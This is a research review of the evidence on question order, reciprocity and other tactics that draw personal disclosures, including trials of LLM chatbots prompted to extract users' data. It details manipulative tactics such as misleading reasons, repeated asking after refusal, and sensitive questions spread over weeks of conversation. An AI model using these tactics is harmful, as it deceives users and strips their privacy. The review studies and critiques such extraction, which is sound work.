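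People sometimes notice when an agent says little about itself. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) studied a robot that disclosed things about itself while it worked with people on a task. Participants disclosed more when the robot directly prompted them, but this didn't make them more engaged in the rest of the interaction. One complained that the robot had mentioned its degrees of freedom, meaning the number of ways it could move, but little else about itself. Another felt that it deflected personal questions, and that when pressed "it seemed to run out of details". The robot had described supposed past conversations with other people, but participants may not have counted that as self-disclosure.

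One participant explained, unprompted, that people normally offer something as small as a favorite color in the hope of hearing the other person's. People who notice the robot doing this aren't always alarmed. Someone who talked with a version that disclosed less found it funny when the robot began to describe itself.

In the robot listening experiment, a participant who got signals without replies called the robot's comments awkward and felt that it wasn't paying attention. People who also got replies were more forgiving of its mistakes, such as badly timed signals. Themistocleous and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that people saw the unrelated statements in their study as an attempt to distract them from the request for data.

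These remarks come from a few interviews, so they can't show how often people notice or whether noticing makes them stop disclosing. The robot in *From Small Talk to Rapport* also gave itself away by running out of things to say. A chatbot built on a current language model could keep inventing details for as long as the user asked.

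## The order of questions

Winning trust by giving something or by listening takes an agent time, which is one reason to ask intrusive questions late in a conversation. Survey advice has long favored the same order. Themistocleous (2016), in *Examining the factors that influence the voluntary disclosure of information by consumers*, traces this advice to Payne, who told questionnaire writers in 1951 to begin with easy questions and end with objectionable ones.

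Sequencing is the order in which a questioner asks more and less intrusive questions. In a rising order the most intrusive question comes last, and in a falling order it comes first. Supporters of the rising order, including Moon, expect answering easy questions to prepare people for harder ones. The rising order also resembles the way acquaintances get to know each other, since people usually ask where someone works before asking about their marriage.

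The argument for asking questions in falling order of sensitivity is that people judge each question by comparing it with others. A question about drinking may seem rude after one about favorite restaurants but mild after one about infidelity. If so, opening with the most sensitive question would lead people to disclose more in response to all the rest. The two main experiments on this dispute gave opposite results.

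### Opening with the worst question

Acquisti and colleagues' research on herding also included four studies of question order. The researchers asked respondents whether they had engaged in various embarrassing or otherwise sensitive behaviors frequently, sometimes, at least once or never. In the first study (2a), people admitted more when the questions ran from most to least sensitive than when they ran from least to most.

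Study 2b examined why. People judged the same questions less intrusive when they were asked in order from most to least intrusive. Acquisti and colleagues concluded that the first questions in a survey set the standard by which people judge the later ones.

The other two studies tried to change that standard. In study 2c the researchers raised privacy concerns at the outset, and in study 2d they had respondents consider how intrusive a different set of questions was. Both changed the effect of question order. This makes sense if people take their standard from whatever questions they have in mind, because someone who already has a standard depends less on the first question. Study 2d is especially useful because the idea that easy answers warm people up doesn't obviously explain why thinking about other questions would matter.

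### One questionnaire in two orders

Comparison is only one of several ways in which order could affect disclosure. A small example shows how they differ. It uses six questions from a British experiment, with the average intrusiveness that about 120 people gave them on a ten-point scale in Themistocleous's preliminary test:

| Question | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|
| How many times a week do you go to a restaurant? | 1.7 |
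| Which stores' loyalty cards do you have? | 3.0 |
| How much alcohol do you drink in a week? | 4.1 |
| Have you witnessed a serious crime and failed to report or stop it? | 5.3 |
| Have you ever tried illegal drugs? | 6.5 |
| How many sexual partners have you had? | 7.9 |

A hypothetical woman answers any question whose intrusiveness feels like 6 or less to her and declines the rest. If order made no difference, she would answer the four least intrusive questions and decline the other two, whether the questioner started with the least or the most intrusive. The effect sizes below are invented.

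Foot in the door is the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people readier to agree to a larger one. Say that each answer raises her limit by half a point. In rising order her limit has reached 8 by the time she gets to drugs, so she answers that and then the question about sexual partners. In falling order she declines both before she has had a chance to warm up. (Themistocleous and colleagues use the same name for the advantage of the falling order, but it normally refers to starting small.)

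People may stay consistent with a refusal as well as with an answer. If each refusal also lowers her limit by half a point, then in falling order her first two refusals bring it down to 5. She now declines the question about the crime, which she would have answered if it had come first.

With contrast, her limit stays at 6, but how harsh a question feels shifts away from the previous question's rating. Suppose it shifts by half the gap between the two ratings. The drugs question then feels like a 5.8 when it follows the one about sexual partners, so she answers it. In rising order it feels like a 7.1, so she declines.

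The respondent might also leave at the first question that goes too far. If the questions run from least to most intrusive, the questioner already has four answers by then, whereas in the reverse order she leaves at the first question without answering any.

| What order does | Answers in rising order | Answers in falling order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Foot in the door | 6 | 4 |
| Consistency | 6 | 3 |
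| Contrast | 4 | 5 |
| Leaving early | 4 | 0 |

Three of the four mechanisms favor the rising order, so a count of answers can't show which of them is at work. Researchers have to look at which questions people decline. Foot in the door increases answers to the intrusive questions at the end of a rising order but doesn't affect the mild ones. Consistency also reduces answers to milder questions that follow a refusal. Contrast should help most just after the most intrusive question, and it can't make the opening question easier. More than one mechanism can also affect the same person. Someone may find the drugs question milder after the one about sex but still be annoyed enough to leave.

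### Twenty-seven versions

Themistocleous and colleagues varied the order of questions in the same experiment that compared reasons with unrelated facts. The questions came in rising, falling or random order. Before each question, some participants read that more than 90 percent of others had disclosed the information, some read that fewer than 45 percent had, and some read no figure. Both figures were invented. Combining the three orders, the three figure conditions and the three kinds of statement gave 27 versions of the questionnaire, each of which went to about 47 of the 1,276 participants.

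| | Average share of the 18 questions answered |
|---|---|
| Rising order | 93.9% |
| Random order | 91.4% |
| Falling order | 89.8% |
| Told that most others disclosed | 94.0% |
| No figure | 91.8% |
| Told that most others did not | 89.4% |

The rising order did better than both the random and falling orders, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. The difference between rising and falling is modest, about three quarters of one question per person.

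The experiment seems to be the one in Themistocleous's 2016 thesis, funded by the credit-reporting company Experian. The thesis has ten more participants, but 25 of the 27 groups are exactly the same size. If so, the data are at least ten years old. In the thesis's more detailed analysis, order accounted for 1.4 percent of the variation in how many questions people answered, messages about others for 1.6 percent, and statements before the questions for 0.6 percent.

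The thesis also divides the 18 questions into six mild, six medium and six intrusive ones. The rising order got more answers than the falling order in each set. Contrast can't explain this, because it predicts that mild questions will get more answers when they follow intrusive ones. Foot in the door explains why the rising order got more answers to intrusive questions, but not why it got more answers to mild ones. Consistency explains both results, but so would irritation at an unfamiliar company asking about one's sex life, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

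Participants also rated how embarrassed and exposed the questions made them feel, and how much they trusted the company. Those who had the rising order felt less exposed and trusted the company more, even though they had only just answered its most intrusive questions. When Themistocleous asked how much money they would want for disclosing everything, they named £68 on average, compared with £107 after either of the other orders. Those averages leave out 81 extreme answers, one of which was £19 billion. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein also found, in *What is privacy worth?*, that the value people placed on their data depended on the order in which they considered different offers for it.

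### When two devices do worse than one

An agent could combine a careful order with reasons and claims about other users. Themistocleous and colleagues expected the full combination of rising order, encouraging figures and reasons to do better than any of its parts. People who got all three answered 96.3 percent of the questions. Here is how that compares with groups that got only one of them:

| Only this device | Share answered | Advantage of all three, in points | Advantage in standard deviations |
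|---|---|---|---|
| Rising order | 92.1% | 4.2 | 0.46 |
| Reasons | 90.2% | 6.1 | 0.47 |
| Encouraging figures | 95.2% | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The last advantage could easily be due to chance. Telling people that nearly everyone else had answered worked about as well alone as with the other two devices. But people were already answering 95 percent of the questions, which left little room for improvement.

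Some combinations lowered disclosure, as Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and Smith, in *Examining the combined effects of questionnaire-design factors that influence the voluntary disclosure*, had already reported. The thesis gives the averages for each order with each kind of statement:

| Percent answered | Reason | Unrelated fact | No statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising order | 94.8 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
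| Random order | 92.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 |
| Falling order | 91.7 | 86.5 | 90.6 |

When people read an unrelated fact about the company, they disclosed slightly more if the questions became more intrusive and clearly less if the questions became less intrusive. Themistocleous suggests that people saw the fact as a decoy when a very intrusive question followed at once. People who read the fact and then got the questions in falling order did trust the company less than those who got them in rising order. However, the overall test of whether a statement's effect depended on question order fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

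Reasons seem to matter more when people have been given grounds for doubt. People who read discouraging figures, showing that most others had declined, answered 86.0 percent of the questions when the company made no statement, 88.4 percent when it added an unrelated fact, and 92.4 percent when it gave a reason. People who read encouraging figures answered 94.4 percent with or without a reason.

The 2026 article also concludes that giving reasons works best when the questions are in rising order, but its numbers don't support this. People who got reasons answered 95.2 percent of the questions in rising order and 91.8 percent in falling order, and the article gives a p-value of 0.006 for the difference. The reported test statistic (t = 1.607) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, and the confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 7.5 points, so the true difference could be zero.

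### Why the experiments disagree

The article on the British result presents it as confirming a prediction that the rising order would get the most disclosure. In the thesis, however, Themistocleous had followed Acquisti's team in expecting the falling order to get the most, and found the opposite. The result still counts, and nobody can accuse the researcher of having looked for it, but it has yet to be confirmed in a study where it was predicted in advance.

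The two experiments drew on different populations. Acquisti's respondents were Americans with an average age of 38, and 65 percent were men. The British participants averaged 27 and were almost evenly split between men and women. Themistocleous found that neither age nor gender significantly affected how much the British participants disclosed. That makes the difference in samples a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because older people could disclose as much as younger ones overall and still react differently to the order of the questions.

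A second possibility is that people who disliked an intrusive opening quit the survey. The British researchers recruited 1,415 people and excluded 139 responses, some because they were incomplete. If more people abandoned the falling questionnaire, the published gap is too small. We can't tell from the final group sizes, because the researchers recruited more people for the groups that had lost the most. Participants were earning £8 an hour and could choose "prefer not to disclose" at any question, so they had little reason to quit. Quitting could explain why a falling order does well in one study and badly in another only if it was easier to quit in one of them, which is conjecture.

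The most promising explanation is that the experiments counted different things. Acquisti's team counted admissions. Themistocleous and colleagues counted answers of any kind, true or false. Suppose that 100 people who have all tried illegal drugs get the question in each order, with these invented results:

| | Decline to answer | Falsely say no | Admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising order | 5 | 50 | 45 |
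| Falling order | 12 | 35 | 53 |

The rising order would win 95 to 88 under the British method, but the falling order would win 53 to 45 under the American one. Both results would be correct if an intrusive opening makes more people refuse but makes it easier for those who remain to tell the truth.

The instructions may have widened the gap. The British researchers asked people to choose "prefer not to disclose" rather than give false information if a question made them uneasy. On Acquisti's answer scale, a respondent who wanted to hide something could choose "never". The same reluctance could therefore appear as a refusal in one experiment and as a denial in the other. Themistocleous similarly suggests that the falling order may be better for questionnaires made up entirely of admissions.

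This doesn't fully explain why Acquisti's respondents found questions less intrusive when they went from most to least sensitive, whereas the British participants felt more exposed after that order. One guess is that contrast needs questions of the same kind. People can easily compare one confession with another, but questions about household savings, cancer and loyalty cards are harder to compare.

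To settle this, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both orders and record separately whether each person admitted, denied, declined or left. They would also need records to identify false denials. For now, the evidence supports predicting that a rising order will get more people to answer, while a falling order may get more of them to confess.

### Order in a conversation

A chatbot user can leave more easily than a paid participant and loses only the help they came for. This should strengthen the advantage of the rising order, since a user who leaves at an intrusive first question discloses nothing. The exception is a user who needs the help badly enough to put up with an intrusive opening.

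Users can also change the subject, and they often set the order themselves. Someone may open a conversation by typing that their wife has left them because of their drinking. If the chatbot then asks their age, job or town, the questions come in falling order of sensitivity, even if nobody planned it. Contrast predicts that these questions will seem trivial next to what the user has just said. Users normally withhold identifying details, according to the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, but they may be less careful right after confiding something painful. No experiment described here has tested this. It would be worth testing because those details connect the confession to a person.

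In most questionnaires a refusal is final. A chatbot can come back to the question later, perhaps in different words or after some sympathy. If a user had a one-in-five chance of giving in each time, independently of what happened before, the chance that they would have answered after k requests would be

1 − 0.8ᵏ

or 49 percent after three requests and 67 percent after five. Real users are unlikely to behave so mechanically. Consistency predicts that someone who has refused once will find it easier to refuse again, and someone who notices the repetition may stop trusting the chatbot altogether. But the calculation shows why one refusal offers limited protection if the agent can keep asking.

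Many chatbots also store facts from earlier conversations for use in later ones. This lets an agent spread increasingly sensitive questions over weeks, asking about work in the first conversation, money in the third and debts in the sixth. The agent has all the earlier answers, though the user may barely remember the questions.

How well a sequence works at that pace probably depends on the mechanism. *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys* reports order experiments in two surveys about privacy. In each survey, four of five experiments changed answers to the reordered questions, but not to attitude questions later in the same questionnaire. These questions were about opinions, so they are only loosely comparable to disclosure. Still, if contrast fades within one questionnaire, it is unlikely to last a week, whereas trust and the habit of confiding could last much longer. A sequence spread over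 many conversations should therefore favor the rising order, although none of these studies followed people for that long.

An agent can also adapt its order to the user, which a printed form can't do. *Improving the prediction of users’ disclosure behavior* (2014) analyzed several datasets on what people chose to disclose. It found that the order of the requests affected how accurately a program could predict those choices, and it found evidence that some orders made people's behavior less variable. For example, if a user answers half of all personal questions with no visible pattern, the program's guesses will be right about half the time. If a different order leads the same user to answer nine questions in ten, the program can guess "yes" every time and be right 90 percent of the time.

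Consistency would produce this effect, because people who repeat their last choice are easy to predict, but the researchers had several possible explanations and had not yet tested them. They raised the possibility of a feedback loop in software that helps people manage their privacy. Adapting the order to a user could make that user more predictable, and better predictions could then help the software adapt the order further. Greater predictability doesn't have to mean more disclosure, since a user who refuses everything is perfectly predictable too. But an agent built to extract information could also use a reliable prediction of refusal, by putting off the question until the prediction changed.

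## What people told chatbots built to collect personal data

Most of the predictions so far come from questionnaires, in which every question is written in advance. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot makes up its own questions. They instructed chatbots to collect personal data and had 502 people talk to them.

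### Twelve chatbots

The team, from King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València, wrote four system prompts. The ordinary version simply chatted. The direct version openly asked for personal information at every turn. The useful-first version helped with the user's request at each turn, then asked for personal information. The sympathetic version also helped and asked, but it added emotional support, short stories about other people and promises of confidentiality. Each version ran on three freely available models: small and large Llama 3 models from Meta, and the small Mistral 7B. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the resulting 12 chatbots.

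The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 98 who had failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or given the same answer to every survey question, which left about 125 people for each version of the chatbot. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes and could talk about anything they liked. They thought the study was about what chatbots are like to use, and learned its full purpose only at the end, when they could withdraw their data.

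A program called NuExtract searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. To check it, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The discount for chance agreement matters because many messages contain nothing personal, so a program that never found anything would often agree with the human. For example, if two coders agree on 95 percent of messages but would agree on 80 percent by chance, kappa is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. NuExtract scored 0.818, while Presidio, an older tool from Microsoft, scored 0.32. NuExtract's score is good enough for comparing the four versions, though the exact totals are less certain.

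The count gives every item the same weight, so revealing a hobby counts as much as revealing income. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often. A chatbot could therefore score high while collecting mostly facts that aren't very sensitive.

### Which version collected the most

The direct and useful-first versions collected the most items, with no significant difference between them. The sympathetic version collected significantly fewer than either, but significantly more than the ordinary version, which got hardly any.

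Much of the gap between the ordinary version and the other three must come from asking. In about 85 percent of its conversations, the ordinary version rarely requested personal data. Comparing it with the others shows that many people will answer a chatbot's personal questions, but not that any tactic makes them more willing. The direct version is a better baseline for testing tactics because it used none. Compared with it, helping first made no difference to the number of items people disclosed, and sympathy reduced that number, although all three versions asked about equally often.

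The study was a weaker test of the effect of helping first than the researchers intended, because in about 54 percent of cases the direct version of the chatbot also dealt with the user's request before asking for personal data. Nobody had told it to, but language models are trained to be helpful. Many people in the two groups must therefore have had similar conversations.

The large Llama model collected significantly more personal data than either small model. It tended to ask several questions at once, and people felt it asked for too much data, though they didn't rate it as riskier. One person told it, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" Mistral collected the least, probably because it asked personal questions in the first two or three exchanges and then gradually shifted to just answering the user.

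### How the result changed in the telling

In the article's introduction, however, Zhan and colleagues write that reciprocity techniques were "most effective in collecting more personal data", which contradicts their results. Near the end of the article, they write more accurately that sympathetic chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data". In their conference slides, they again call the sympathetic version the most effective of the three data-collecting versions. That is defensible if "effective" means getting believable answers without alarming people, but wrong if it means getting the most answers.

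People shared more personal information with a chatbot that simply asked for it than with one that first used empathy or emotional support to gain their trust. They shared less with an ordinary chatbot than with either. Euronews (2025) focused on the empathetic approach, reporting that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that used it.

In the article's appendix, Zhan and colleagues say that the most successful chatbots were the useful-first and sympathetic versions on the large Llama model. Yet the sympathetic version trailed the direct version overall, which is hard to explain unless the versions ranked differently on that model.

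*AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a King's College London press release about the trial, states that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. This figure is not in the text of the article or the slides, and the release doesn't explain how it was calculated. "Up to" suggests that it is the most successful chatbot's result divided by an ordinary one's. Since the ordinary version collected almost nothing, a small change in its result would change such a ratio a lot. If the ordinary chatbot averaged 0.4 items and the most successful one averaged 5, the ratio would be 12.5, but if the ordinary chatbot averaged 0.2, the ratio would be 25.

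### Risk, trust and false answers

After the conversation, participants rated their chatbot on five-point scales. They considered the direct and useful-first versions significantly riskier for their privacy than the sympathetic and ordinary ones, and their questions less relevant and less justified. The sympathetic version did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on trust, relevance or justification.

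People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the useful-first version. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one participant wrote. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic version, although a few people found its stories about others inauthentic. One told it, "You're just an AI," and asked why it wanted the information.

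Participants were also more likely to say they had given false or incomplete information to the direct and useful-first versions. Some did so openly. One introduced himself as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and another would say only that they came from a small city.

The researchers checked these reports against Prolific's records of age, gender, country and similar facts, and also counted obvious pseudonyms as false. They took a random sample of 70 people who said they had given false data. Of the 41 they could check, 40 had done so. They took another 70 who said their data was real, and could check 20 of them. Three of those had given facts that didn't match the records. Here is which version the 40 confirmed fakers had talked to:

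| Version | People with confirmed false data |
|---|---|
| Direct | 16 |
| Useful first | 17 |
| Sympathetic | 4 |
| Ordinary | 3 |

The first two versions account for 82.5 percent of the fakers the researchers caught. The researchers could catch only people who had mentioned something checkable, and the ordinary version gave people little reason to, so these numbers don't measure how common faking was. Comparing the direct version with the sympathetic one is fairer, since both asked about equally often. The researchers caught 16 fakers with the direct version and 4 with the sympathetic one, which is a wide gap even allowing for the smaller number of facts the sympathetic version collected.

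Prolific's records can't show whether people were honest about anything embarrassing. Someone who tells a sympathetic chatbot their real age may still understate their drinking. The mothers on welfare gave friendly interviewers more false answers when the truth would have made them look bad, and people rarely look bad because of their age or where they live. The trial therefore supports the claim that people fake fewer basic details when a chatbot is sympathetic, but it doesn't show whether they also become more candid about drugs or debts.

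### Comparison with a web form

The researchers later gave 50 new participants a web form instead of a chatbot. The form offered a more personalized chat in return for personal details, and had 14 items such as age, income and religion, plus a box for anything else. Only 12 people, or 24 percent, provided any information. The researchers compared this with two of their chatbot groups, in which 97.5 percent of people (useful first) and 93 percent (sympathetic) revealed something.

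That gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison favors the chatbots in several ways. The form had a button for continuing without giving any data, whereas chatbot users had to ignore or refuse each question. The form also asked for data before people had received any help. The researchers compared the form with the two chatbots they considered most successful.

The article also contrasts the share of people who completed the whole form (6 percent) with the share of the chatbots' questions that people answered (more than 80 percent), but these are different measures. If a chatbot asked ten questions and each person had an 88 percent chance of answering each one, independently of the others, about 28 percent of people (0.88¹⁰) would answer all ten, and that is the figure to compare with the form's 6 percent.

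The chatbots got much fuller answers than the form did. The form's open box drew three responses, one of them "I like country music". A participant who asked the sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to describe how the couple had met at 16 and how the participant's mother opposed the marriage. Four of the 12 people who filled in any of the form gave false details, including all three who completed it.

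### How far the trial applies

The participants had each completed at least 500 paid tasks with an approval rate of 98 percent or more. They were used to answering researchers' questions and may have trusted a study's chatbot more than one they found online. Both would lead them to reveal more in the trial than people would elsewhere. But they also had less at stake than a user who urgently needs advice, which would lead them to reveal less. Participants faked details that Prolific already had, which Zhan and colleagues take as a sign of realistic behavior. Participants also said they would be about as willing to share the same information with commercial chatbots.

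Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial can't show what happens as trust builds over weeks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable ones have since replaced them. The large Llama model collected more personal data than the small ones, partly because it conversed more naturally, so newer models might collect even more, though they might also be harder to set up for this purpose. Using test messages instead of people, Zhan and colleagues found that their models responded similarly to GPT-4o, but that comparison is also out of date.

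### Looking for one particular kind of fact

The chatbots in that trial collected any personal information they could. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the similar name, had half of their chatbots look for a particular kind of information, such as finances or health. The 84 participants, mostly students, were recruited in China and had nine conversations each. The baseline chatbot had the same aim as the others and also tried to seem natural, but used no particular tactic. The rest used one of four tactics, switched among them at random, or chose among them based on how willing and able to disclose the user seemed.

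| Tactic | Conversations that yielded the targeted kind of information |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Assuming something false, so that the user corrects it | 46.2% |
| Moving gradually from harmless subjects | 49.5% |
| Mentioning what other people do | 53.5% |
| Switching at random | 56.8% |
| Giving a misleading reason for asking | 63.3% |
| Adapting to the user | 73.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report that tactics increased success by 205.4 percent, from a baseline of 20.2 percent to an average of 61.7 percent. But in the table, the baseline is 32.7 percent and the six tactics average 57.1 percent, an increase of about 75 percent. The article doesn't explain why the baselines differ. It also reports that mentioning other people yielded a targeted item in 53.5 percent of conversations, but an average of only 0.31 targeted items per conversation. If both figures describe the same conversations,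 they can't both be right, because the average would have to be at least 0.535.

Each of the 14 groups had only about six people, so one talkative participant could change a group's result considerably. The significance test for differences between tactics also seems to treat several conversations by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In this trial, chatbots looking for a particular kind of fact often got it, and the tactics may have helped, but the ranking of the tactics is too uncertain to rely on.

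In one conversation, a student who wanted help with studying gave the chatbot a phone number after it offered to set up reminders. In another, a user organizing files at work refused to share a password because company policy forbade it. The policy meant this user didn't have to judge whether the chatbot's reason for asking was plausible.

Participants generally thought the chatbot asked questions to help it do the task. One said it was hard to refuse a chatbot that seemed so enthusiastic. When the adaptive version sought specific facts, participants did not rate it significantly lower than the baseline for trust or satisfaction, although groups of six could be too small to show a real difference. To protect participants' anonymity, nobody checked whether their answers were true, but participants said afterward that they had used genuine information.

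### What people would take back

People may also reveal details that nobody needs. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. A second group could edit the transcript first, and a third could edit it with a program that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording, such as "young adult" instead of "18 years old".

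With the program's help, people removed significantly more identifying information, and their answers remained about as clear and relevant. People who edited without help sometimes added new disclosures. All three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy. This suggests that people overlook some of what they give away and would take it back if someone pointed it out. The chatbot was conducting an ordinary research interview, so people can disclose more than they realize even to a chatbot that isn't malicious.

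### Companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people may use them for months. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a three-week study by Lee and others, in which users made deeper disclosures to a chatbot that disclosed things about itself. It also describes an experiment by Ho and others, in which disclosing emotions had similar effects whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Trained humans wrote the replies in that experiment, whichever the participants believed.

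People sometimes tell AI companions things far more sensitive than their age or hobbies. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to sort users' chat histories by how much they disclosed. Users who disclosed the least mentioned daily routines or dating plans, while those who disclosed the most described personal struggles and distress, including suicidal thoughts.

This is evidence of what people will confide, but not of how much more they disclose because a chatbot asks. People often open a companion app because they want to talk about something painful, and lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use one. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) points out that users may feel they are confiding in a friend, even though a company holds the data.

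### The predictions against the evidence

The 502-person trial was not designed to test the predictions from survey research, and it leaves most of them open:

| Prediction | Result of the 502-person trial |
|---|---|
| Audience: people disclose more when nobody seems to be listening | Not tested |
| Wording: excuses, hints about what is normal and presuming questions change what people admit | Not tested |
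| Bundling: people disclose more when the answer is part of a task | Some support from participants' comments |
| Reciprocity: help or sympathy gets more than asking alone | Contradicted for the number of items |
| Order: milder questions first get more answers, harsher ones first more admissions | Not tested |

**Audience.** All the participants were typing to a program in a research study, and the researchers didn't vary who seemed to be listening, so the comparison with the form is only indirect evidence about the effect of audience. It fits the earlier suggestion that people treat a chatbot like an interviewer when deciding how much detail to give, but it is little evidence about how they treat embarrassing facts. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reports that Rhim and others found more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more, but with slightly more social desirability bias,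 which fits both halves of the suggestion. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on subjects such as money and crime, though this doesn't show that they answered truthfully.

**Wording.** The chatbots composed their own questions, so nobody got the same question in two wordings. The sympathetic chatbot reassured people and told them about others, but it also did much else. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, mentioning what other people do produced the most disclosures overall but the fewest of the targeted kind. This roughly fits the herding experiments, in which hearing about other people's admissions made respondents more open about unrelated subjects. But the group had only six people, so the result may equally be chance.

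**Bundling.** People objected most when a question had nothing to do with why they were using the chatbot. One participant asked the useful-first version for advice about changing jobs, and it asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills, and eventually had to repeat the original request. Zhang and colleagues' participants, however, accepted questions that seemed to serve the task. This supports the idea that people answer more readily when a fact seems necessary, but neither trial asked for the same fact with and without a task. People also disclosed more to the large Llama model, which tended to ask several questions at once, but it was also better at conversation, so asking questions together may not be the reason.

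**Reciprocity.** Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the useful-first version would collect the most, but it did no better than plain asking. The overlap between the two versions weakens that result. The result for sympathy is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with Lee's three-week study and most of the earlier experiments on chatbots that disclose things about themselves, possibly because those researchers measured the depth of people's disclosures while Zhan and colleagues counted items. A chatbot that asks for age, gender and country can collect three items in one reply, while one that asks how a breakup felt may get a long and intimate answer containing only one or two. Sympathy could also need more than 20 minutes to have an effect.

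**Order.** The researchers did not give the chatbots fixed question orders that could be compared. One participant had already told the useful-first version about siblings, including names, addresses and childhood memories, when it suddenly asked for contact information. The participant felt "odd and distracted by this". Asking late doesn't help if the request comes out of nowhere. Zhang and colleagues' gradual tactic did better than their baseline, but they didn't test a chatbot that started with the most sensitive question.

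### A program that learns what to ask next

Instead of following a fixed order, a program could learn by trial and error which kind of question to ask at each point. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, tried this with a method called reinforcement prompt selection. Their setting was legal advice, where a lawyer may need facts that a client is reluctant to mention. At each turn, the program chooses among a few styles of questioning, such as inviting the client to tell the story freely or asking about a gap in it. A language model then writes the question. The program gets a reward after each answer:

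reward = (d₀ − d₁) / d₀

Here d₀ is the distance between the agent's information and the true facts before the answer, and d₁ is the distance afterward. Reducing the distance from 10 to 8 gives a reward of 0.2, and so does reducing it from 5 to 4. Dividing by d₀ keeps the reward from shrinking as the remaining distance gets smaller.

Instead of recruiting people, the researchers had a language model play the defendant in each of 1,000 Chinese criminal cases, with instructions that discouraged it from revealing unfavorable facts. By the end of the conversations, the learned method scored higher than any single style of questioning. It also beat a language model that devised its own strategy as it went along. In a second set of more detailed cases, the learned method started behind the others but later overtook them. Inviting the defendant to talk freely came second in that set, which suggests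 that asking narrow questions too early can make an agent miss information.

This is weak evidence about people because the clients were simulated. Wang and colleagues assume that a client will reveal an unfavorable fact if the question is relevant and specific enough. A real client might lie, take offense or end the conversation even when asked such a question.

The score is also flawed because it measures accuracy more than how much the client gave away. It averages how closely each fact the agent extracted resembles the nearest true fact. An agent that found one fact out of ten and got it exactly right would score 1, while one that found nine and got each of them nearly right might score 0.9. The score also doesn't separate facts the client was hiding from facts they would have volunteered. Finally, it rises as the agent gets closer to the truth, whereas the reward formula requires a distance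 that falls. As written, the formula would reward the agent for getting things wrong, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign in practice.

Calculating the reward also requires knowing the true facts. Wang and colleagues had them because they started from case files, but an operator usually doesn't know the truth about a real user in advance. An operator could train the program on simulated users and then deploy it on real people, but the experiment doesn't show whether what the program learned would still work.

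## When asking becomes manipulation

A nurse who wants a true answer about drinking may say that plenty of people drink more than they meant to, then ask how many drinks the patient has in a week. A life insurer's chatbot could say the same to a customer who thinks it is offering health tips, and most people would object only to the chatbot. An agent can also collect a great deal by simply asking, as the direct version did in the 502-person trial. A monitor that flagged forgiving wording would therefore flag the nurse's question but miss a chatbot that asked bluntly.

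Four tests might do better. They concern whether the user needs to answer, whether the information belongs in that setting, whether the technique would survive an explanation, and whether the user gets to think. Each goes wrong somewhere, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same five conversations:

- A clinic's intake agent asks a new patient about alcohol in the nurse's words. Only the clinic's staff see the answer, which they need in order to prescribe safely.
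- A lender's loan assistant asks an applicant whether she has ever gone bankrupt. When she hesitates, it asks four more times, next to a clock counting down to the end of the offer. The deadline is real, and the lender openly says that it is there to hurry people.
- A companion app asks a widower every evening whether he feels lonely. Its developer trained it to keep people coming back, but nobody told it to ask about loneliness.
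- A chatbot that conducts research interviews asks volunteers about illegal drugs. It has explained who is running the study and why, and they can skip any question.
- A woman wants a face cream, and a shop's bot asks if she is pregnant. It says, truthfully, that doctors advise against some creams during pregnancy. It doesn't say that the shop will also use her answer to advertise baby products to her.

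### Need

An agent passes the need test if the user's purpose requires the fact the agent asks for. The definition of extraction used so far is based on this idea, and EU privacy law has a similar principle called data minimization. The test works well for the résumé agent that asks about health problems, and a monitor can often apply it from the transcript alone.

A purpose can be stretched to justify almost any question. If a widower uses an app for company, almost anything about his life could help the app provide it. A lender can make any fact necessary by refusing to lend without it.

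The research interviewer is a counterexample to this test. Volunteers have no need to tell anyone about their drug use, so on a strict reading every sensitive survey fails. We could reply that they want to help with the study, and answering does that. That seems right, but only because they knew what the study was about when they agreed to take part. The test then depends on what the person knew, which a transcript may not show.

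The shop's bot causes the opposite problem. The customer needs to mention a pregnancy to get a suitable cream, so the question passes the test, even though she would mind her answer being used for advertising. The test works better when applied to each use of an answer separately.

### Context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity focuses on where information goes. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that gathering and passing on information should suit the setting and follow its norms. *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of a doctor who shares health records with another doctor. Many patients wouldn't mind that, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

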